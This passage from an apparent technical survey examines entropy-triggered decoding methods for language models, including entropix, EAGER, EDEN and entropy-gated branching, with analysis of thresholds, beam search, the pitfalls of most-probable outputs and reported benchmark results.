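The pause case, which most resembles o1-style reasoning, would rarely occur with these thresholds because it requires many candidates with nearly equal probabilities and very little probability on the remaining tokens. In the sixth row, 20 tokens are equally likely and only 1% of the probability lies outside them, but the varentropy is still seven times the limit in nats.

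High entropy is also rare. Ding and colleagues measured peak entropy in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's solutions and found averages of 3.15 nats in right solutions and 3.79 in wrong ones, both well below the threshold of 5. In bits, these averages are 4.5 and 5.5, so an average wrong solution would cross the threshold about once and an average right one wouldn't. The choice of unit could therefore determine whether the resample case is ever triggered on such a model.

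The last row of the code therefore handles most of the uncertain steps. It draws five candidates for the next token and scores them using entropy, varentropy and attention. But the program computes those measures before it draws any candidate, so they are the same for all five, and the ranking has to come mostly from the candidates' own probabilities. If the score favours probable tokens, the result is close to greedy decoding. For example, at a temperature of 1, five draws from the Australian distribution include Sydney, the most probable token, 99.4% of the time.

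### What evidence exists

In the README, xjdr-alt wrote that "the initial eval results look incredible" and promised a set of evaluations, but these don't seem to have appeared. It is also hard to find a benchmark published by anyone else, a replication with numbers, or a notice that xjdr-alt has abandoned the project. The README describes a plan to split the project into a version for small local models and a larger one for models of up to 405 billion parameters.

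The closest thing to a result is a chart that circulated on social media. Kellogg's *Why is entropix important?* describes the chart as showing significant gains on many benchmarks over an unspecified baseline. Kellogg also mentions a separate implementation with "corroborating results" but gives no figures.

If the unspecified baseline was sampling at a temperature of 1, a sampler that is close to greedy at most of the uncertain steps could beat it easily, especially with a 1B model, just as a lower fixed temperature did on GSM8K. To show that its switching helps, entropix would need to beat both greedy decoding and a low fixed temperature.

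Critics asked for benchmarks at the time, and trq_ agreed that the method needed many evaluations. In the discussion with trq_, tbalsam, a machine-learning practitioner, called the four-case scheme "absolutely silly" and expected any gain in reliability to reduce variety. Replying to another objection, the entropix contributor menhguin said that models compute their own certainty internally and that the sampler uses it. menhguin gave the example of 1274 × 8275, which an ordinary sampler answers immediately even when the model is unsure and needs more working. That is a good reason to add reasoning at uncertain steps, but the early thresholds would rarely have done so.

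*Cautious Next Token Prediction*, which uses a related idea, describes entropix as concurrent work and leaves a comparison with it for the future.

In the documentation for *sampler.py*, part of a program that generates audio one token at a time, one developer describes porting entropix and needing new parameters and thresholds for each model. The developer found the measures too inconsistent to rely on. Suitable attention scores were hard to get because the attention code in a standard library did not provide what the method expected. The pause case had no equivalent because no audio token tells a model to think. The developer still considered entropix a good basis for further work. The report is short, informal and about audio rather than text, but it is one of the few from someone who had no part in promoting the method.

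### Why a threshold doesn't transfer between models

Kellogg used llmri, a tool by xjdr-alt, to plot entropy against varentropy for two language models of similar size. The plot for Qwen 2.5 7B Coder showed fairly clear curves, while the points for Llama 3.1 8B were more scattered. Kellogg concluded that entropix had clearer paths to follow with Qwen, and that using the two together was good for writing code.

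A simpler possible explanation for the clear arches is that the coding model usually splits most of its probability between two tokens. If every choice were between two tokens, all points would lie on one arch, with varentropy rising from zero at zero entropy to a peak of 0.44, then falling back to zero at 0.69 nats of entropy. The arches aren't evidence of better code, but they suggest that the same cutoffs would divide the two models' steps very differently.

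*EAGER* (Scalena et al.) provides much better evidence because it tests the same thresholds on four models. Its basic method starts with one solution and splits it in two when entropy reaches the threshold, up to 32 solutions. The table shows the reported average number of solutions per problem on AIME 2025.

| Threshold | SmolLM 3B | Qwen3 4B | DeepSeek 8B | gpt-oss 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 28.8 | 18.4 | 17.4 | 31.1 |
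| 2.2 | 29.9 | 3.1 | 4.9 | 30.0 |
| 2.3 | 27.8 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 31.4 |
| 2.4 | 27.6 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 29.8 |
| 2.5 | 17.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 26.1 |

At a threshold of 2.3, gpt-oss almost always reaches the maximum and Qwen3 hardly ever branches. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the smallest model behaves like the largest. Qwen3 found at least one correct solution for 77% of problems at a threshold of 2.0 but only 60% at 2.3, mainly because it made fewer attempts.

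A threshold's effect also depends on the temperature, because EAGER measures entropy after applying the temperature. With a threshold of 2.2, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 0.9 increased the DeepSeek model's average number of solutions from 4.9 to 11.3.

Programs that estimate entropy from only the most probable tokens can also get different values. TreeAdv and EAGER both use the 20 most probable tokens, but only EAGER rescales their probabilities to sum to one. For the step with a 0.9 favourite and 100 others sharing 0.1, the full entropy is 0.79 nats, TreeAdv's formula gives 0.23 and EAGER's gives 0.16. A threshold of 0.2 would be above EAGER's value but below the other two.

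With 20 tokens, neither formula can exceed the logarithm of 20, which is 2.996 nats or 4.32 bits. So a program using such an estimate could never trigger entropix's resample case, and if it measures entropy in nats, it couldn't trigger the pause case either.

### Percentile thresholds

An alternative to an absolute entropy threshold is to select a share of tokens. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a training method, sets the threshold separately for each solution, for instance at the 90th percentile of that solution's entropies. The threshold then adapts to the problem's difficulty and the model. This is especially useful during training, where a model tends to grow more confident and its entropy might eventually stop exceeding a fixed threshold.

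A percentile within each solution always selects the same share of tokens. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, it marks about 100, even if none has an entropy above 0.1 nats. It therefore can't save computation on easy problems, which is the main purpose of EAGER. Computing the percentile also requires the complete solution, which is available to a training program but not to a decoder that must act on the next token.

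Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Centroids as Intrinsic Rewards for Test-Time Scaling*, also work with completed solutions and select one of them. They consider single tokens too noisy, partly because models are often confident about digits even when the whole step is uncertain, so they group uncertain tokens into phases. A phase begins at a token in the top 1% by entropy and ends when two tokens in a row fall within the bottom 80%, so a single confident digit doesn't end a phase in the middle of an uncertain calculation.

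Zhao and colleagues used the same percentages for models from 14 to 480 billion parameters. Choosing a solution by the position of its uncertain phases beat the average single solution in all 30 combinations of five models and six benchmarks in their tables, so the percentages evidently worked without retuning. However, they did not compare the percentages with absolute thresholds tuned for each model, and their method had 32 or 64 solutions to choose from.

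For live decoding, a designer can combine the two approaches by running the model on a few hundred typical problems, pooling all the entropies, and using their 99th percentile as a fixed threshold. This fits the threshold to the model and doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Entropy can then cross the threshold more often on hard problems than on easy ones. The designer would have to repeat the measurement after changing the model, the temperature or the way entropy is estimated.

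### Calibrating on ten problems

Scalena and colleagues chose each model's threshold using only 10 problems from MATH-500. They tried values between 1.8 and 2.7, picked one that gave a good balance between tokens used and problems solved, and kept it unchanged for all their benchmarks. For the basic method, the thresholds were 2.0 for Qwen3 and the DeepSeek model, 2.2 for gpt-oss and 2.5 for SmolLM.

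They then tested whether the choice of threshold depended on the problems used. They drew five sets of 10 problems from each of three sources: MATH-500, the easier GSM8K, and ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles. For each set, they chose one threshold for the basic method and another for the full method, which uses correct answers to decide where to apply more computation. Of the 30 thresholds, 27 matched those chosen in the main experiments.

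| Problems used | Basic method | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 2.0 in all five runs | 2.5 in four runs, 2.1 in one |
| GSM8K | 2.0 in three runs, 2.1 in two | 2.5 in all five runs |
| ZebraLogic | 2.0 in all five runs | 2.5 in all five runs |

This is encouraging for anyone who has to set a threshold with few labelled problems, and the results for school mathematics and logic puzzles agree more than one might expect. But all 30 runs used Qwen3-4B, so they test whether a threshold holds across sets of problems for that model, not whether the procedure is equally stable for the others. With 10 problems, the share solved can change only in steps of 10 percentage points, so small differences in accuracy have little effect on which threshold is chosen.

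A deviation of 0.1 could also change the amount of computation considerably. For Qwen3 on AIME 2025, the number of solutions fell from 18.4 at a threshold of 2.0 to 3.1 at 2.2.

A threshold that works across tasks can still lead to different amounts of branching. At a threshold of 2.0, Qwen3 produced an average of 6.2 solutions per programming problem and 26.8 per graduate-level science question. EAGER is partly designed to vary branching in this way, but this makes compute use on one kind of task a poor guide to compute use on another. Recording how often the trigger fires on each task, as well as the threshold, would therefore be useful.

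### Which hosted models allow it

A program running entropix or EAGER on a model hosted by someone else needs the token probabilities at each step and a way to act on them before the next token is chosen. In 2024, trq_ pointed out that OpenAI's interface returned probabilities but did not let a program branch, insert a reasoning token or ask the user a question partway through an answer.

Since then, vendors have removed some of the remaining controls. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many vendors' models, states in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k. Its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same change for Claude 5 Sonnet. OpenRouter ignores these settings if a user sends them, so an experiment run through it could compare several temperatures on one of these models and find no difference, because none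 of them took effect. A developer reported in *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?* that a request to Opus 4.7 with non-default values failed with an error.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 accept a temperature and a top-p limit only when the user turns reasoning off, according to *feat(openai/azure): enable temperature when reasoning_effort=none for…*, a change henry-fung proposed to another program's code. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a temperature while reasoning is on, according to the documentation for LiteLLM, a tool for calling many vendors' models. The reseller EvoLink adds that users can't turn reasoning off for that model, so they can't set its temperature at all.

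Access to probabilities is less clear. On OpenAI's reference page for one of its interfaces, *Create chat completion*, the response format still includes a field for log-probabilities, but the example for GPT-6.2 Astra leaves it empty. OpenAI warns there that reasoning models don't support every parameter, and EvoLink lists log-probabilities among the options that vary by model. When OpenAI returns them, it gives at most the 20 most probable tokens at each position, so the entropy calculated from them is again capped at 3.00 nats.

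Even a model that accepts a temperature setting applies it to the whole request. Changing it at every token would take a separate request per token, so a 10,000-token solution would need 10,000 requests. In practice, building such a scheme requires a model with downloadable weights and control over the program that runs it.

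## Branching at uncertain tokens and keeping the most probable sequence

Entropix's branch case widens the sampling range but still follows a single path. EDEN (entropy-informed decoding), developed by Evans and colleagues, continues several partial texts at once. It opens more branches where entropy is higher and returns the text with the highest probability, adjusted for length. Unlike entropy-gated branching and EAGER, it uses no verifier or vote, so it can improve accuracy only if more probable answers are more often correct.

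### Beam search

EDEN is a variant of beam search, the usual method for finding probable texts. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text because it picks the most probable next token at each step, regardless of what follows. Suppose a model can begin an answer with "The" (probability 0.6) or "It" (0.4). The best continuation after "The" has a probability of 0.5, and the best after "It" has 0.9. Greedy decoding starts with "The" and produces a text with a probability of 0.30, although the best text starting with "It" has a probability of 0.36.

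With a width of n, beam search repeats three steps:

1. It extends each partial text with every token in the vocabulary.
2. It adds the new token's log-probability to the text's total.
3. It keeps the n texts with the highest totals and discards the rest.

The search keeps complete texts in the beam without extending them, and it stops when the best text in the beam is complete. A width of 1 is greedy decoding, and a width of 2 finds the better text in the example. Beam search takes about n times as much computation as greedy decoding, even at steps where only one next token makes sense. Evans and colleagues designed EDEN to avoid that extra computation.

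### How EDEN searches

The designer sets a cap, B_max, on the number of branches and a maximum length, T. The program then

1. decodes the answer greedily once, which gives a first score to beat;
2. computes the entropy H of the next token for every partial text;
3. sets the number of branches to B_max × H/log|V|, rounded to a whole number but never below 1, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary;
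4. extends the text with that many of the most probable tokens;
5. discards any text that can no longer beat the best score so far;
6. keeps at most B_max texts and returns to step 2.

When the search ends, the program returns the text with the highest score, s/t^α, where s is the text's total log-probability and t is its length in tokens. Every extra token lowers the total, and the exponent α sets how strongly the score corrects for this. Suppose a 20-token answer has a total of −6 and a 100-token answer has a total of −20. The short answer scores higher with α = 0, but with α = 1 the score is the average log-probability per token, so the long answer scores higher (−0.2 against −0.3).

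To decide what to discard, the program computes the best and worst scores that an unfinished text could still reach. The best case gives every remaining token a probability of 1, and the worst case gives each one 1/|V|:

upper bound = s/T^α, lower bound = (s − (T − t) log|V|)/T^α.

The program discards a text when its upper bound is below the highest score or lower bound found so far. This never removes a text that could still win, but it removes few texts overall. With α = 1 and a maximum of 400 tokens, a 100-token text with a total of −20 has an upper bound of −0.05. If the greedy answer scored −0.2, the text's total would have to fall below −80 before the program discarded it.

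### How uncertain a step must be

Llama-3.2-3B, the model in the main experiments, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the maximum entropy is 11.76 nats. The experiments used a cap of 5. The rule rounds down in an appendix but rounds to the nearest integer in the paper's main text. The table shows the entropy required for each number of branches.

| Branches | Rounding to the nearest integer | Rounding down |
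|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.53 nats | 4.70 nats |
| 3 | 5.88 | 7.06 |
| 4 | 8.23 | 9.41 |
| 5 | 10.59 | 11.76 |

Even the lower requirement for a second branch is an entropy equal to that of an even choice among 34 tokens. A choice between two contradictory numbers has an entropy of at most 0.69 nats, so EDEN would not branch there. In the Australian example, where the entropy is 1.00 nats, it would follow only Sydney. If Llama's entropy peaks are like those of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 3.79 nats in wrong solutions, EDEN would open a second branch only about once in a typical wrong solution, or hardly ever if it rounds down.

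The reported expansion counts look too high for such rare branching. Evans and colleagues count 1,200 expansions for beam search with a width of 3, which is 3 texts times 400 tokens, so an expansion seems to be one text continued by one token. EDEN averaged 598 expansions on GSM8K, 840 on MATH500, 965 on HumanEval and 1,018 on SciBench, a set of college-level science problems. If every answer used all 400 tokens, EDEN continued an average of 1.5 to 2.5 texts at each step, and more if the answers were shorter.

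The two can still be consistent, because both texts continue after a branch. A single branch at step 202 of a 400-token answer would produce 202 + 2 × 198 = 598 expansions. The amount of computation then depends largely on how early the first branches occur, and brief uncertainty at the start adds computation for the rest of the answer.

Another possibility is that the program divides entropy by a smaller maximum. Evans and colleagues define the maximum over the full vocabulary, but allow a reduced set of tokens when a user combines EDEN with top-k or top-p. They must have changed the maximum in at least one experiment, which simulated a commercial interface that returns at most 20 token probabilities. With the full-vocabulary maximum, a second branch requires 3.53 nats. Entropy over 20 tokens can't reach that, so EDEN would never have branched and would have matched greedy decoding, but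 it did better. Dividing by log 20 lowers the requirement to 0.90 nats, or 1.20 when rounding down. The paper doesn't link to code that would show which maximum the main experiments used, so it would help to record how often a rebuilt version of EDEN branches.

The saving over beam search is also uncertain. Beam search has exactly 1,200 expansions on all four benchmarks, although answers differ in length, so this figure is probably the maximum rather than a measured average. Evans and colleagues also don't say whether EDEN's counts include the initial greedy answer. If the counts exclude it, adding up to 400 expansions could put EDEN above 1,200 on every benchmark except GSM8K.

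When EDEN branches, the candidates may differ only in wording. In *SEMIE*, Evans, Ganesh and Ardon argue that branching on token entropy wastes computation on continuations with the same meaning. Their method samples continuations and branches according to semantic entropy instead, and they report better accuracy than token-level branching for the same amount of generated text.

### What the theorem proves

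Evans and colleagues support the rule with a theorem about finding probable texts. They define each candidate token's value as its log-probability plus the highest log-probability the rest of the text could reach. The program can only estimate these values. Its regret is the total value it loses over all steps by choosing worse tokens.

The theorem says that if entropy varies between steps, some rule of the form

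B = max(1, ⌊a·φ(H) + b⌋)

has lower expected regret than any fixed number of branches with the same total budget. Here φ is a function that rises with entropy, and a and b are positive constants. The proof assumes that

- the errors in the estimates have no heavy tails and shrink as the program spends more computation on a step;
- tokens that lead to similar next-token distributions also lead to similar values for the rest of the text;
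- the gap between the best token and its rivals narrows as entropy rises.

To test the second assumption, they slightly altered the inputs to Llama-3.2-3B and found that the log-probability of the continuation usually changed little. The third assumption is harder to accept in general, because when two tokens split nearly all the probability almost equally, the gap between them is narrow but the entropy is only about 0.69 nats.

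The proof also needs a large budget. It bounds the chance of a mistake at a step by A·e^(−κm), where m is the computation spent there, A grows with the number of plausible tokens and κ grows with the gap between them. Suppose a confident step has A = 1 and κ = 1, an uncertain one has A = 1.05 and κ = 0.1, and the program has two units of computation. Splitting them equally gives a combined bound of 1.32. Moving half a unit from the confident step to the uncertain one raises the bound to 1.51, while moving half a unit the other way lowers it to 1.22. The uncertain step is so hard that a little more computation there barely lowers the bound on its mistakes. A corollary in the appendix requires a "large enough" budget, but a program limited to five branches may not have one.

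Evans and colleagues add an explicit limit on regret, proportional to

Σ exp(−c·mₜ·Δ²),

where mₜ is the computation at step t, Δ is the smallest gap at any step and c is a constant. For a given total, this sum is lowest when every step gets the same amount. It therefore doesn't favour adaptive branching over a fixed width.

Evans and colleagues define a better continuation as a more probable one, so even if all its assumptions hold, their theorem doesn't show that answers will be correct more often. Researchers in machine translation had already studied whether more probable text helps users.

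### When the most probable text is a bad one

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. Exact search is feasible because each added token lowers a text's probability, so the program can abandon any partial translation that is already less probable than a complete one. The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences. Beam search with a width of 10 had a BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, of 30.3, while exact search scored only 2.1. Beam search worked well partly because it failed to find the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences.

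Adjusting for length helped but did not remove the problem. On roughly half of the sentences, those where the longer search finished, dividing by length raised the BLEU score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4, still below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search.

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, explain that a translation model spreads its probability over a huge number of sentences. On test data from outside the training set, 1,000 samples covered, on average, less than 10% of the total probability for each of six translation directions. They call the most probable translation "essentially arbitrary". Their alternative, minimum Bayes risk decoding, draws several samples and picks the one most similar to the others on average. With 30 samples, it did better than beam search on average for languages with little training data, but worse between English and German.

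A perfectly trained model can have the same problem. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) imagine a scientific paper for which 2^100 abstracts would be equally good. Suppose that one training example in a trillion is bad, and that it is equally likely to be any of ten bad texts. Each bad text then has a probability of 10⁻¹³, while each good abstract has less than 10⁻³⁰. The most probable output is therefore a bad text, although sampling would almost never produce one. They also searched real language models and found that LLaMA-7B's most probable reply was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts, compared with 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, which are versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. When LLaMA's most probable reply was not empty, the prompt usually asked for a fact with a single answer.

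The danger therefore depends on how many outputs are valid. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, compared translation with grammar correction, where a sentence has few good corrections. Translation quality peaked at a beam width of 4 and then fell sharply. Grammar correction quality levelled off at a width of about 10 without getting worse, and the most probable correction had on average 40% of the total probability.

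Mathematics falls between the two, because a problem has one right answer but many ways to write the solution. Suppose a model can write a correct solution in ten ways, each with a probability of 6%, and a wrong solution in one way with a probability of 10%. The correct answer has a total probability of 60%, so a majority vote over enough samples would find it. A perfect search for the most probable text would return the wrong solution, because it is more probable than any single correct one.

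EDEN is partly protected from the worst failures because it follows at most five texts and adjusts for length. In Stahlberg and Byrne's test, beam search with a width of 10 never returned an empty translation. But this protection comes from limiting the search, and by the theorem's standard a more thorough search is better.

Zenn and Geiping tested the link between probability and correctness in recent language models. Across different problems in a benchmark, models trained to follow instructions were usually more accurate on problems where their answers were more probable. This can happen because some problems are easier than others. But EDEN chooses among answers to the same problem, and there the correlation averaged about zero on five of six benchmarks, including HumanEval, and was positive on the sixth, MATH500. It also tended to be higher on problems that the model usually solved.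 Choosing by probability should therefore help most in mathematics and on problems the model can usually solve.

### Results on mathematics, science and code

Evans and colleagues allowed each method one final answer per problem and capped answers at 400 tokens. The table shows accuracy in percent for Llama-3.2-3B, with 95% confidence intervals. Best-of-5 returns the highest-scoring of five sampled answers.

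| Benchmark | Greedy | Best-of-5 | Majority of 5 | Beam search, width 3 | EDEN, cap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73.5 ± 2.4 | 78.2 ± 2.3 | 78.7 ± 2.2 | 81.5 ± 2.2 | 80.5 ± 2.2 |
| MATH500 | 27.4 ± 3.8 | 28.2 ± 3.8 | 30.8 ± 4.1 | 29.2 ± 4.0 | 32.8 ± 4.0 |
| HumanEval | 27.0 ± 7.1 | 27.0 ± 7.1 | 19.6 ± 5.8 | 28.8 ± 7.1 | 31.3 ± 7.4 |
| SciBench | 4.9 ± 1.7 | 5.2 ± 1.7 | 4.1 ± 1.4 | 6.9 ± 1.8 | 7.4 ± 2.0 |

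EDEN's clearest gain is over greedy decoding on GSM8K, where their intervals don't overlap. Beam search has a similar gain there, so EDEN's gain may come from searching rather than from using entropy to direct the search. On the other three benchmarks, EDEN's interval overlaps with greedy decoding's.

None of the differences between EDEN and beam search is clear. EDEN is one point behind on GSM8K, and its leads elsewhere are well within the intervals. It leads by 18 problems out of 500 on MATH500 and by about four problems on HumanEval. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two methods are equal, especially when both answer the same problems, but Evans and colleagues' own statistical model puts the chance that EDEN is better overall at only about 77%. The results are better evidence that EDEN roughly matches beam search than that it improves on it.

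The gains over greedy decoding are largest on GSM8K (7.0 points) and MATH500 (5.4 points), as one would expect from Zenn and Geiping's findings. However, Zenn and Geiping also found that beam search often did worse than sampling at a temperature of 0.25. They used other models and allowed up to 3,072 tokens.

The 400-token cap may explain part of the disagreement. A solution that needs 450 tokens is cut off before its final answer, so a method can gain accuracy by favouring shorter solutions. Evans and colleagues raised the cap to 1,000 for a Mistral model because its answers were longer. They did not report how many of Llama's answers reached the cap.

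EDEN also did at least as well as beam search on three other models, although most differences were small:

| Model | Benchmark | Greedy | Beam search | EDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | GSM8K | 32% | 35% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 1B | MATH500 | 19% | 20% | 21% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | GSM8K | 64% | 69% | 73% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | MATH500 | 23% | 27% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K, 100 problems | 37% | 46% | 47% |

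On HumanEval, EDEN tied with beam search for Gemma and Granite. On SciBench, it tied for Gemma and led by one point for Granite. The best evidence that EDEN can be more accurate than beam search is its four-point lead for Granite on GSM8K. That lead amounts to about 50 problems if the test used the full set, while the lead for Mistral is one problem.

These experiments don't include a version of EDEN that branches equally often but at random steps, which would show whether using entropy to choose where to branch helps. In a further test on HumanEval, EDEN was more accurate than beam search for a similar number of expansions, with caps from 3 to 9. But EDEN also starts from a greedy answer, prunes differently and can keep more texts than beam search, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of entropy.

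Evans and colleagues also tried having EDEN choose its answer by log-probability plus a bonus from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Accuracy on 50 MATH500 problems rose from 32% to 36%, but that is only two more correct answers, too few to establish a gain. The bonus does give the search information about correctness that the model's own probabilities may lack.

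## Branching at uncertain tokens and choosing by vote or verifier

A scheme that branches produces several solutions and has to pick one. EDEN picks the most probable. The usual alternatives are a majority vote over the final answers and a verifier, a separate model that scores partial or finished solutions. The choice matters because a model often gets the right answer in only a minority of its attempts. When Scalena and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, gpt-oss 20B gave the right answer at least once for 96% of the questions, but the majority answer was right for only 68%.

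The 96% is a pass@k score, which counts a question as solved if any of the k sampled answers is correct. GPQA questions have four options, so 32 random guesses would include the right one 99.99% of the time. A branching scheme can therefore raise pass@k just by varying its answers more.

### How EAGER branches

EAGER starts each problem with a single solution. At every token, the program

1. computes the next-token probabilities and the entropy of the 20 most probable tokens;
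2. samples a token as usual if the entropy is below the threshold, or if the number of solutions has reached a cap, M;
3. otherwise makes a copy of the solution, then continues one version with the most probable token and the other with the second most probable;
4. does the same for every unfinished solution until all of them end.

EAGER generates the text before a fork only once, because both branches share it. It also stops looking for forks once 1,000 tokens have passed since the last one. Most of the saving comes from problems where entropy rarely reaches the threshold, because EAGER may then generate one solution instead of 32. The published pseudocode counts only unfinished solutions towards the cap, so code copied from it can exceed the cap unless it also counts finished ones.

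Forking into the top two tokens can give the less likely one too much weight in a later vote. Suppose the model chooses token A four times as often as token B, and 70% of the solutions that continue from A are right, compared with 20% from B. Among independent samples that took one of these tokens, 60% would be right. If each branch produces the same number of solutions, only 45% are right, and if the wrong solutions all give the same answer, the majority changes from right to wrong. Branches also share any mistake made before the fork, so a vote among 32 of them is less informative than a vote among 32 independent samples.

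### Who gets the saved computation

Unlike the basic variant of EAGER, the adaptive and full variants reassign some of the unused solution budget to hard problems, up to a total of 2M solutions (64 when the cap, M, is 32).

The adaptive variant gives them to problems that reached the cap, assuming these still have routes worth exploring, and doesn't require the correct answers. The full variant checks the solutions against the correct answers and tries again only on problems with no right solution so far. If such a problem had fewer than M solutions, it also lowers the threshold by 20%. The full variant can therefore be used when training a model on problems with known answers, but not when a user is trying to find the answer.

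Qwen3-4B's results on AIME 2025 show how much the answer key contributes. The full variant's first pass, at a threshold of 2.5, rarely branches and produces about one solution per problem, which is correct for 18 of the 30 problems. The program then uses the answer key to identify the other 12 and retries them at a threshold of 2.0. The final average across all 30 problems is 15 solutions, which implies about 35 for each of the 12 retried.

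Retrying only the failures raises the average pass rate even if the model gets no better. For example, a model might have a 50% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. If the first attempt is right, the program stops and records a pass rate of 100%. If it is wrong, 36 more attempts bring the pass rate to about 49% on average. The expected pass rate is therefore 74% rather than 50%. This effect may account for all of the rise in Qwen3-4B's pass rate from 62% with parallel sampling to 69% with the full variant. Scalena and colleagues did not test ordinary sampling with the same answer key used to retry failures.

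### EAGER's results

The table shows Qwen3-4B's results on AIME 2025 with a cap of 32.

| Method | Uses correct answers | Pass@k | Tokens, relative to parallel sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel sampling (32 independent solutions) | No | 80% | 100% |
| Basic | No | 77% | 47% |
| Adaptive | No | 80% | 53% or 71% |
| Full | Yes | 83% | 41% or 71% |

Two rows have two token figures because the paper gives different counts in different places. The scores correspond to 24, 23, 24 and 25 problems out of 30, so they differ by at most two problems. Without the answer key, EAGER found right answers to about as many problems as parallel sampling and used fewer tokens.

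Majority-vote accuracy is more informative for a user without an answer key. Each cell below gives the percentage for parallel sampling, then for the basic variant.

| Model | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | HumanEval Plus (code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 70, 70 | 51, 51 | 82, 79 |
| DeepSeek 8B | 67, 60 | 15, 25 | 90, 85 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 83, 80 | 68, 71 | 83, 88 |

The basic variant was better in three cases, worse in four and equal in two, while using between 36% and 84% of the tokens. Its largest gain, for DeepSeek on GPQA-Diamond, is not credible, because neither score is better than guessing among four options. *Fork-Think with Confidence* reports 66.9% for what appears to be the same model with a vote among 32 solutions, so EAGER's scoring program probably misread many answers. Scalena and colleagues don't report majority-vote accuracy for the adaptive variant, although they recommend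 that variant when the answers are unknown.

Branching did worst with DeepSeek 8B on the Harvard-MIT tournament. Parallel sampling found a right answer to 17 of the 30 problems, compared with 13 for the basic branching variant, 14 for the adaptive one and 15 for the full one. Majority-vote accuracy fell from 43% with parallel sampling to 37% with the basic variant, which used a third as many tokens and averaged 18 solutions per problem. At three other thresholds, the full variant matched parallel sampling by finding a right answer to 17 problems.

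The largest gains came from SmolLM 3B, but its baseline was faulty. At a temperature of 0.6, the model often got stuck repeating a phrase such as "The answer is:". On AIME 2025, parallel sampling had a pass@k of 53%, and its majority vote was never correct. The full variant raised pass@k to 73% and majority-vote accuracy to 33%. The relative increase in pass@k is 37%, which is the headline gain in the abstract by Scalena and colleagues.

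Raising the temperature to 0.9 reduced the repetition by 59%. Parallel sampling then had a pass@k of 63% and a majority-vote accuracy of 37%. The full variant, at the same threshold as before, matched both scores with a third fewer tokens. At other thresholds, its pass@k ranged from 53% to 70%. Raising the temperature therefore achieved most of the original gain without branching or an answer key.

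A program can also save tokens on easy problems without measuring entropy. Early-stopping self-consistency samples solutions in small batches and stops when all the solutions in a batch give the same answer. With Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, it matched the 80% pass@k of EAGER's adaptive variant and used slightly fewer tokens (65% of the total for parallel sampling, compared with 71%). However, it took about 25 hours, compared with about 8 for the adaptive variant, because its batches have to run one after another.

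### Ranking branches with a verifier

Entropy-gated branching replaces the vote with a verifier that guides the search as it goes. It comes from the study in which Li and colleagues counted 39 flawed steps at 50 entropy spikes. The program keeps up to four partial solutions. In each round, it

1. writes the next reasoning step of each solution, up to a line break;
2. goes back to the first token where entropy exceeded the threshold, if there was one, and generates four continuations from there;
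3. removes exact duplicates;
4. scores all the candidates with the verifier and keeps the best four.

The main baseline is a beam search over whole reasoning steps that uses the same verifier, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model trained to judge mathematical reasoning. The beam search generates four continuations of each of the four partial solutions, so the verifier scores 16 candidates per round. The entropy-gated version generates seven candidates if only one of the four partial solutions has an entropy spike.

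The results for Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K help separate the contributions of the verifier and the gate.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard decoding, one solution | 36.4% |
| Majority vote among 16 solutions | 52.4% |
| Beam search with the verifier | 63.0% |
| Entropy-gated branching with the verifier | 61.9% |

On this benchmark, voting raises accuracy by 16 points without a verifier, and searching with the verifier adds almost 11 more. Using entropy to decide when to branch lowers accuracy by one point but makes the search faster. Li and colleagues report that, across all their benchmarks, this entropy-gated version ran 31% to 75% faster than beam search.

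The verifier has about seven times as many parameters as the model it guides. Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.1% on GSM8K with standard decoding and no verifier, so someone with enough memory for the verifier would do better on this test by running a larger model.

Across the full set of results, which covers six models and five benchmarks, entropy-gated branching was more accurate than beam search in 20 of the 30 comparisons, less accurate in eight and equal in two. Qwen models account for 13 of the wins, while the Llama models had seven wins, six losses and two ties. Li and colleagues suggest that branching at every step fills the beam with similar candidates, some of which the verifier wrongly ranks above better ones. The size of one of the largest leads, for Qwen3-4B on the Level II finance exam, is uncertain because the gated version scored 60.8% but the paper gives beam search's score as both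 52.3% and 58.3%.

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different verifier, based on Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows average accuracy across MATH-500, GSM8K and two finance exams.

| Model | Verifier | Beam search | Entropy-gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-based, 8B | 42.8% | 44.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen-based, 7B | 46.1% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-based, 8B | 65.8% | 68.7% |
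| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen-based, 7B | 67.4% | 70.0% |

For the Llama model, switching to the Qwen-based verifier improved beam search by 3.4 points, while the gate's effect ranged from −0.5 to +1.7 points. For the Qwen model, the gate helped more (2.6 to 2.8 points) than the change of verifier (1.4 to 1.6). The gate seems to do more for Qwen models than save time.

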